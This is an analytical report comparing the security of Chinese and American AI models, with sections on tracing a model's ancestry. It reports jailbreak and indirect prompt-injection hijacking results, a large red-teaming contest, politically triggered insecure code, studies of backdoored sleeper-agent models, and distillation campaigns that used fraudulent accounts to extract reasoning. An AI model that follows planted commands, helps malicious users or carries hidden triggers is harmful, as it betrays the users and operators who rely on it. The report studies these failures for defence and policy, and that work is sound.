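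Another test measured how well the models resist *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request so that a model helps with something it would normally refuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading in the DeepSeek models' answers as in the American models' answers.

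The White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign developer. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) notes that the results apply only to the DeepSeek versions tested.

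### The later evaluations

CAISI has since evaluated several newer Chinese models, but it has published few comparable security results.

| Main model evaluated | Published | Hijacking | Malicious requests | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | 12 times more likely than leading American models | Responded to 94%, against 8% | Four times as many, across DeepSeek's models |
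| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Refused most hacking requests with a stated malicious purpose | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not reported | Attempted offensive hacking tasks | Not reported |

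For the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI asked models questions in four languages and measured the average share of Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. In Chinese, K2 Thinking scored about the same as R1-0528. Its score was much lower in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but it measures agreement with official claims, not refusals. The scores are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek result because CAISI had added questions.

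Origin probably does affect whether a model repeats the Chinese government's claims. Chinese content rules and Chinese training text are more plausible explanations than the publication of model weights, which gives developers no obvious reason to repeat those claims. It is less clear why Chinese law would make a model easier to hijack.

The GLM-5.2 evaluation is the most useful of the later ones on security. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, released the model in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 public hijacking attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but not for as long as the closed American models.

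GLM-5.2 was less consistent in refusing harmful requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the public jailbreak that worked best against it. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building software attacks with no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models.

CAISI's most recent Kimi evaluation, run with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. These results are evidence of what K3 could do for a criminal, but they provide little evidence about the risk to a company that uses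 K3 in customer service. They also do not show that American safeguards are better, because the two institutes switched off system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability.

Results like these go out of date quickly. In 2025, CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best model and cost 35 percent less. By May 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, according to NIST. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST has identified Zhipu's model as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks so far.

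### Chinese against American, or open against closed?

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in openness as well as origin, because the Chinese models are open-weight and most of the American ones are closed. The provider of a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse and fix a weakness for every customer, while a company that downloads a model has to add such protections itself.

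CAISI's method widened this difference in the GLM-5.2 evaluation. It ran the closed American models with their providers' extra safeguards, including filters for dangerous subjects, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without extra safeguards, as a company hosting its own copy might. This fairly compares what a customer would get, but it can't show whether Chinese developers train less secure models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models from local weights in its 2025 evaluation. That evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the headline figures do not show how it compared with DeepSeek's models.

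*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that offers some evidence on whether openness explains the gap. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without knowing which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

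Attackers succeeded at least once against every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, did worst, with 8.5 percent of attempts succeeding, compared with 4.8 percent for Kimi K2 and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The open-weight models, including one from Meta, were generally weaker than the Claude and GPT models. This suggests openness matters, but openness can't explain Gemini's result. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 53 percent worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51 percent on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, which is also American and closed.

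Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training method affect its resistance more than its general ability does. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models were in the contest, though hiding the models' names made it harder for participants to favour one. CAISI helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparing the security of the particular models a company might adopt. It does not suggest using nationality as a guide.

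A more direct comparison came in November 2026, when the American company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with other open-weight models from both countries. For the hijacking test, Reflection ran 949 trials per model, planting the same message each time in material that the agent read. It then repeated the trials with a short standing instruction to ignore commands in such material.

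| Open-weight model | Country | Hijacked | Hijacked, with the instruction | Declined harmful hacking requests | Helped a malicious user as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.4% | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 0.1% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | 0.6% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 0.9% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 13.7% |
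| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 17.9% | 0.5% | 36.9% | 52.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 1.2% | 0.3% | 82.8% | 44.1% |
| Beam | US | 3.1% | 0.3% | 88.9% | 14.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 32.5% | 5.2% | 81.2% | 47.0% |
| Inkling | US | 43.4% | 1.1% | 80.2% | 37.0% |

Five of the six Chinese models resisted hijacking better than any of these American ones. Nemotron's low rate is partly misleading, because it completed few tasks even when nobody attacked it. gpt-oss may have done poorly because it dates from August 2025, but Inkling came out in the same month as Kimi K3. Reflection had no commercial reason to make Chinese competitors look better than Beam, which makes the result more believable. However, the test covered only one fixed attack, and an attacker who adapted to each model might get different results.

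DeepSeek's two Flash models are the clearest evidence against origin as the cause. The hijacking rate fell from 17.9 percent for V4 Flash to zero for V4.1 Flash, although the developer and the law it operates under stayed the same. The standing instruction cut Inkling's rate from 43.4 percent to 1.1 percent, so much of the risk depends on how a company sets up its agent.

The results on harmful requests are less favourable to Chinese developers. In ordinary conversations, all four American models in the table declined more harmful hacking requests than any Chinese model, though Inkling was less than a point ahead of Qwen. Openness can't explain the difference, because all of these models are open-weight. Chinese developers may spend less on this kind of safety training, or they may make different choices about which requests their models should refuse. Beam's score may overstate its performance,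 because Reflection used the same tests to guide its training.

Even this pattern did not hold when the models worked as agents. In longer exchanges where a malicious user gradually pushed the model towards a harmful action, most of the Chinese models gave in less often than the American ones. None of these scenarios involved hacking or weapons. A regulator comparing security by origin would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the test it chose.

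A high refusal rate does little to stop criminals who host an open-weight model themselves, because they can get around its safeguards. It can still help a business stop its customers from misusing a chatbot.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests one way Chinese censorship could itself cause a security problem. Researchers at the American security company ran R1's downloaded weights, which ruled out any effect from filters on DeepSeek's servers. They gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a few irrelevant words about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet.

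The researchers tested 121 variations, with five attempts at each task, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored the security of the code. It was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 answers that a person had also scored.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added words, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

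R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1's reasoning contained a plan for a full answer, but it then refused.

The 27.2 percent figure is uncertain, partly because each variation produced at most 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. With 121 variations, a few such differences would be likely even if the words had no effect, and CrowdStrike does not report correcting for this. But the Chinese government considers all the words CrowdStrike highlights sensitive, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

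CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Party's line, the model may have learned to associate these groups with something bad, and that association may have made its code less secure.

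CrowdStrike offers this only as a possibility. One way to test it is to check whether American models write worse code for groups they describe with hostility. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State in its variations but published no figures on how that affected the American models.

No one seems to have independently replicated the result yet. CrowdStrike found a similar and often stronger pattern in the version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into Llama, so starting from American weights did not prevent the problem. If the proposed explanation is right, Chinese content rules could indirectly make code less secure. But CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025, and the effect might be much weaker in a model such as GLM 5.2, which is more willing to criticise China.

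### Deliberate backdoors

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor could write sound code for most customers and flawed code for a chosen target. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

Testing can't rule out a backdoor, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. If a model behaves properly on 30,000 randomly chosen prompts, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves on no more than about one in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. But a backdoor's trigger might never occur in ordinary prompts. Even a five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10<sup>20</sup> sequences.

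Researchers have built such models to study them. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers would find. For some simple kinds of model, even studying the weights would not reveal it.

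Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese-developed model. The House committees' report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published. The lack of a public example is only mildly reassuring, since a good backdoor would be hard to find. But publishing weights would be a risky way to spread one, because thousands of people keep permanent copies and a single discovery could ruin the developer's business abroad.

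The same doubt applies to American models whose training data is secret. Outsiders also can't examine the weights of the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the provider can change the model after a customer has tested it.

Publishing the training data would help, but nobody could read trillions of tokens or easily confirm that the developer used nothing else. An outsider can also put harmful text on websites that developers are likely to collect data from, so a company in any country could unknowingly release a compromised model.

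Malware in the files that accompany the weights is a more conventional danger. TechRepublic mentions a flaw in widely used software from Hugging Face that let a malicious configuration file run code on a user's computer. This risk is easier to manage than a backdoor in the weights because security teams can look for such files and isolate the machine that opens them.

Origin still matters for deliberate backdoors, because China's intelligence law could make it hard for a developer to refuse an order to plant one. The operator of a power grid could reasonably worry about this even if the model passes every test. But this concern depends on a judgement about the Chinese state. DeepSeek's poor hijacking scores in 2025 do little to support the concern, because ordinary weaknesses in training could produce the same scores.

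## Can anyone tell which model another was made from?

An examiner who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether one started from the other, even after a lot of fine-tuning. An examiner who sees only the models' answers will often be right but will make more mistakes. Distillation is much harder to prove, because the new model contains none of its teacher's weights. The best evidence is usually in the records of the company that developed the teacher model.

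### With both sets of weights

A *provenance test* is a statistical check on whether a developer made one model from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on how training begins. A developer who trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers, and two models count as independent if they started from different random numbers. A fine-tuned copy is not independent of the original model because it started from the original's finished weights.

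Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. Reordering them does not change the model's answers, provided that their connections move with them, and training from scratch is as likely to produce one order as another. Unit 500 in one model would therefore resemble unit 500 in an unrelated model only by chance. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 500 still resembles the original, because fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them.

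Zhu and colleagues shuffle one model's units many times and check whether the real order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. This gives a *p-value*, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and uses a rank correlation to measure how closely the pairs follow the original order. It then combines the results from all the layers.

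The researchers tried these tests on 21 models that share the design of Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama, which makes 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. The faster version gave Llama 2 and its descendants p-values below 10<sup>−307</sup>, too small for the computer to store. One of those descendants, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta used to train Llama 2. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore very unlikely to hide a model's ancestry from someone who has the weights.

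A developer can more easily hide a model's origin on purpose, by fine-tuning someone else's model and then shuffling its units. The shuffling doesn't change the model's answers, but it defeats the tests above. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this case. It uses two sets of weights that belong to the same units, so both sets must be shuffled in the same way for the model to keep working. The test matches the two models' units using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree.

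This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it worked well in practice. Its p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while those for related pairs were almost zero. The related pairs' p-values stayed very small when the researchers replaced the main component of any one layer with a version trained from scratch. The test also works on models of different designs. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 that Meta had reused in two smaller models.

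Similar training did not cause false alarms. The researchers trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights and compared them at four stages. The lowest result from the new test was 0.027, which is suspicious by the usual 5 percent standard but far above the values for models that are actually related.

A positive result does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Release dates will often settle that. The bigger obstacle is access to the models' weights. Anyone can download Kimi's, but Cursor's customers can't download Composer 2's, so they could not have used these tests to find out that Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi.

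### With only the model's answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for products that an examiner can only question. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still behaves much like its parent. The examiner gives both models the same short, random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often they continue with the same word. (Strictly, the test compares tokens, which may be parts of words.)

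Unrelated models agree fairly often too, so the examiner also needs *control models*, which have similar abilities but are not ancestors of the product. The examiner identifies a model as a parent only if the product agrees with it significantly more often than with every control.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real parent-child relationships. With 1,000 prompts, it found 86 percent of these relationships in a collection of general-purpose models but only 68 percent in a larger and more varied collection.

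Using more prompts helped the test find real relationships, but also made it slightly more likely to identify the wrong parent. A small set of prompts reveals only strong similarities, which usually come from shared descent, while a larger set also reveals weaker ones that can come from shared training data.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, about 55 percent of the parents the test named were correct in the general-purpose collection, and fewer than 10 percent were correct in the varied one. An examiner investigating a coding model needs other coding models as controls, or ordinary similarities between coding models will look like evidence that one was made from another.

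Heavy fine-tuning is a more serious problem here than for weight tests. Nikolić and colleagues warn that it can make a model too different from its parent for the test to work, though they don't say how much training that takes. Zhu and colleagues report that, by one measure of output similarity, Code Llama was further from its ancestor, Llama 2, than two unrelated models were. Their weight tests still identified the relationship easily.

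Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the developer was not trying to evade the test. A developer who wanted to evade it could add some randomness to the product's answers. The models in their study had at most four billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's, so the error rates may differ for the models that regulators care about most.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a supplier built its assistant on a particular Qwen model. The agency sends the same 1,000 prompts to the assistant, the Qwen model and one unrelated model. The assistant's next word matches Qwen's 620 times and the unrelated model's 540 times.

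The agency can compare the two rates with a z-test, which expresses the gap as a multiple of the variation one would expect from the choice of prompts. The rates are 0.62 and 0.54, and their average is 0.58. If the agency treats the two counts as independent, the calculation is:

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(0.58 × 0.42 × 2/1,000) = 0.080 / 0.022 ≈ 3.6

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in Qwen's favour would occur about once in 7,000 tests. The counts are not independent, because all three models received the same prompts and some prompts are easier to match than others. Accounting for this usually makes the evidence stronger. For example, if 450 prompts produced a match with both models, a test that allowed for the overlap would give a z of about 5.

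The assistant does agree with Qwen more often than with this one other model, but that isn't enough to show that the supplier started from Qwen's weights. The assistant and Qwen may have learned from much of the same text, or the unrelated model may be a poor comparison. A match rate of 62 percent is also not unusual, since the two most similar pretrained models in one of Nikolić and colleagues' collections agreed on 64 percent of prompts.

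If the agency has no particular suspect and tests many possible parents, some may match by chance. If it tested 100 unrelated models and accepted any result below the usual 5 percent threshold, it should expect about five false matches. The simplest correction is to divide 5 percent by the number of tests. The table shows how much stronger the evidence must then be, and how many prompts the agency would need if the match rates stayed at 62 and 54 percent. The last row uses Quartz's count of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

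| Number of tests | Threshold for the p-value | z needed | Is 3.6 enough? | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 | Yes | about 210 |
| 57 | 0.0009 | 3.1 | Yes | about 750 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.9 | No | about 1,150 |
| 113,000 | 0.0000004 | 4.9 | No | about 1,840 |

Fewer than 2,000 prompts would therefore be enough to guard against chance matches, even with a huge number of suspects. Suspects that resemble each other are a harder problem. Nikolić and colleagues' method first finds the model that agrees with the product most often, then requires it to beat every other candidate and control, using a version of this correction called Holm-Bonferroni. Suppose a second Qwen model matched the assistant 600 times. The gap between 620 and 600 gives a z of only 0.9, so the test would not identify a parent.

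An agency enforcing an origin rule might not need to identify the exact parent. If the two leading candidates are both Alibaba's and both match clearly better than every non-Chinese model, the agency has fairly good evidence of Chinese ancestry. But if one of them is an American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen, the agency still can't tell whose product the supplier started from.

### Fingerprints and newer tests

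A developer can also prepare for such disputes by training a *fingerprint* into its model, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a supposedly new model gives the same answer, its maker probably started from the fingerprinted weights. Nikolić and colleagues note that this requires changing the original model's training, and that similar hidden marks often don't survive ordinary customisation. Fingerprinting also helps only if the original developer cooperates. Alibaba could mark Qwen to enforce its licence, but it has little reason to give the secret prompts to an American regulator.

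Other methods look for fingerprints that a model already has. *Stemma* (2026) builds test questions from the probabilities that the suspected parent assigns to possible next words, and then needs only the product's ordinary text answers. Anyone can get those probabilities for Kimi or Qwen by running the published weights, but only Anthropic and its partners could get them for Claude. The method allows for differences in how companies run a model, but it assumes that the supplier has not altered the product to detect or filter the test questions.

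*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test for distinguishing a model built on another from one that only shares its training data. Models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. If the original developer shuffled its data at random, how well an unrelated model remembers each text should not depend on that order, even if it trained on all the same data. A model whose memory does follow the original's training order was probably built on the original, and the test can calculate an exact p-value.

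The examiner needs the original training data and a record of the order in which it was used, which Chinese developers of open-weight models rarely publish. The examiner must also either obtain a lot of text from the suspected copy or retrain several models. Alibaba could use the test if it suspected someone of copying Qwen, but the test would be of little use to an American agency without Alibaba's help.

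### Distillation copies no weights

Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. Their tests should therefore find no link between Inkling and one of its teachers, Kimi. A test that compares models' answers might detect a student's resemblance to its teacher, but the student could have picked up the same habits from chatbot transcripts on the web. Nikolić and colleagues' error rates are for models that started from another model's weights, so they are a poor guide to distillation.

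The teacher's provider has better evidence, because it can see who is asking questions. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which reportedly targeted mostly practical skills, such as coding, data analysis and operating a computer.

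Anthropic says it used information attached to the requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers at the company. DeepSeek used some of those accounts to ask Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these alternatives to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

Request records are good evidence that a company collected a model's answers. They do not show which of its own models the company trained on those answers, or how much the training helped. Only the company's training records would show that.

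### The joint advisory

US officials took up these complaints. In April, Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed public account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), on 8 September.

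The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which they call Z.AI) sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

The advisory alleges that the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. It says they also tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning. CyberInsider adds that they checked whether American providers had deliberately made the answers worse. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

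The agencies' evidence about particular models is thinner. For each company, they list the American models it used and the skills it wanted, but these entries cite no request records, training files or tests of the finished models. The agencies may have such evidence and be unwilling to publish it, but for now outsiders can't check the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

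Some details in the agencies' account are also inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a list of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025. The full identifier of Sonnet 4.5, which a user quotes in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), dates it to 29 September 2025. DeepSeek could have used it for a later update of V3, but not in the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, which also rests on Anthropic's records, but they are a reason not to treat the lists as precise histories of each model.

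The useful evidence is in American companies' own records of account activity, so the agencies advise them to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and to share what they find with other providers. Companies can do this without access to the Chinese models.

### Did Moonshot train Kimi K3 on Claude?

The most public dispute is about Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, which was Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called it a "heist". Neither published proof. The September advisory repeated the claim that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, but gave no date.

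Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other companies' models and attributed its abilities to its own innovations. One of its employees, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, by the blogger ignacyr, gives the gap as 37 days, which would put Fable's release on 9 June. Anthropic temporarily switched off its most advanced models in June because of the new licence requirement, so Xian may have been counting from Fable's return.

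Even 37 days is very little time. Nathan Lambert, whom Just Security quotes, concluded that Fable 5, as a teacher, probably had no impact on K3. He and Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect, explain the technical reasons in their podcast *Open models recap*. Distillation helps most early in post-training, when a developer trains a model on sample answers. If the samples include the teacher's reasoning and tool use, they can give the student a good start in a field such as coding.

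Distillation is less useful in the later reinforcement learning, which matters more for a leading model's abilities. A developer might want a model like Fable to grade the student's practice runs, but a large training effort has tens of millions of them. Using Fable to grade them all would be extremely expensive, and waiting for its answers would slow the training. Lambert adds that researchers who train models on sample reasoning have not found that the strongest model is always the best teacher.

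Lambert openly supports open-weight models, but his argument about timing is sound. To benefit from Fable, Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, train on them and finish the later stages in about five weeks. Moonshot could have added a little Fable data late in the process, but most of K3's abilities can't have come from Fable.

Moonshot could still have used older Claude models, since Anthropic's account of 3.4 million exchanges dates from months before K3, which left plenty of time to train on them. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert allows for some distillation but thinks it contributed relatively little at most. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, is more convinced that Moonshot distilled Claude and thinks it probably used Fable, but he agrees that distillation is far from the whole explanation. On the public evidence, Moonshot likely trained on some of Claude's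 answers, but K3 is unlikely to owe most of its ability to them.

### Models that call themselves Claude

K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and many people took this as evidence that it was made from Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten runs when asked directly who it was on 17 July. Three days later, it gave the right name every time, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The paper also cites a study by Ryan Greenblatt, in which most of K3's claims to be Claude were responses to one wording of the question.

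A model has no special access to the facts of its own training. It answers a question about its name the way it answers any other question, by predicting likely text. The name it gives may have come from web pages in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, for example, often calls itself ChatGPT.

Models often misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey of 102 models that were sent 56 requests each. Thirty-eight of the models named a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5 did so in 39 percent of its answers, and a version of DeepSeek V3.2 in 77 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked its name in Chinese, it answered ChatGPT, and when it was asked which company had developed it, it answered DeepSeek. Such answers don't prove distillation, because by that reasoning Anthropic would have copied DeepSeek.

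Greenblatt also found that K3 could reproduce Claude's dated version names, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", when he supplied the beginning of its answer. The same names appear in software that uses Claude and in users' posts about it, so this is less incriminating than it looks. He reports that real Claude models never describe themselves this way in his test, which suggests that K3 learned the names from somewhere other than Claude's answers about itself.

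Writing style is slightly better evidence, because a developer is less likely to notice and remove stylistic habits. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88 percent of its answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you". K3 did so in 11 percent and GPT-5.2 in none. K3's punctuation was also closer to GPT-5.2's than to Claude's. The researchers chose these habits by hand after seeing some answers, so the comparison is exploratory, but it doesn't suggest that K3 is a close imitation of Claude.

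A correct name also proves little, because a developer that distils Claude can replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. Developers also seem to train their models not to call themselves ChatGPT, since earlier models embarrassed them by doing so. The companies most careful to hide distillation are therefore the least likely to release a model that gives the wrong name.

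### What documents can add

The easiest way to learn a model's ancestry is to read its developer's account. Many developers publish a *model card*, a page that describes how they made a model and what it is for. Perplexity and Microsoft have both stated in model cards that they started from DeepSeek's R1. Developers can also use a card to disclose distillation, which no test of the model's weights would find.

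The statistical tests themselves depend on such records, because researchers can measure a test's error rate only if they already know which models are related. Zhu and colleagues chose models with public documentation of their ancestry. Nikolić and colleagues compiled their larger collection automatically and had less opportunity to verify it, so some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in the records.

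A developer with a commercial reason to hide a model's ancestry can leave it out of the model card. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by the blogger cozypet, describes how Anysphere left Composer 2's ancestry out of its launch post. The launch post credited the model's improvement partly to the company's "first continued pretraining run", which implies an existing base model, but it never named that model, Kimi K2.5. The charts comparing Composer 2 with its competitors also left out Kimi. A clue in the product's programming interface exposed the connection, and customers might still not know about it if Anysphere had removed that clue.

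The AI bill of materials that the House committees propose would make disclosure routine, and an agency could search these inventories when the government restricted a model. This would help a company like DoorDash, which uses many models and has no reason to hide them, as well as honest contractors who don't know what their suppliers use.

But an inventory normally records the supplier's name for a component. Suppose a company in Texas downloads Alibaba's Qwen, fine-tunes it and calls it Lone Star 1. A software firm licenses Lone Star 1 and lists it as a model from Texas, and the firm's customers copy that entry into their own inventories. The firm and its customers have then all signed documents that look accurate but don't mention Alibaba, even though none of them has lied.

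An inventory can partly prevent this by including a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so an inspector could recognise a renamed copy of Qwen. However, changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. Fine-tuning and compression change the weights, so a hash would identify only exact copies.

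An agency could use weight tests by requiring a supplier to give an independent examiner temporary access to its weights. The examiner could then compare them with the main published models from China, and would almost certainly find that Lone Star 1 was made from one of them, despite its new name and further training. Such inspections would be practical for government contracts, where the agency can refuse to buy, but much harder to impose on a foreign company that sells only a hosted service.

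They would not help identify an undisclosed teacher model. An inventory could include teacher models, and Thinking Machines has shown that a developer can list them, but if a company left out the models whose text it used, an examiner with the finished weights would have no reliable way to identify them.

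## When does a modified model stop being foreign?

Even when an American product is known to descend from a Chinese model, someone has to decide whether the law should still treat it as Chinese. No current American rule sets how much retraining would end that treatment. Customs law offers a possible cut-off based on how different the new product is, and European AI law offers one based on how much computing went into it. Neither test reliably shows whether censorship or security flaws remain in the weights.

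### What the companies have disclosed

Anysphere changed its Chinese model the most and has also disclosed the most, though it was silent at launch. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Anysphere chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing base models, partly on how well each predicted the company's own code. Anysphere continued the model's pretraining on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions. The reinforcement learning could adjust all of the model's roughly one trillion weights.

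On Anysphere's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. The gap was smaller on a public test of software repair, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1. Using Kimi's self-reported score of 73.0 would reduce that gap to 0.7 points.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's share of the computing at 85 percent. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, and Cursor had a reason to make its contribution look large after the criticism of Composer 2's launch.

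In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Anysphere therefore had at least an indirect business link to the Chinese developer, a link that Airbnb and DoorDash say they do not have.

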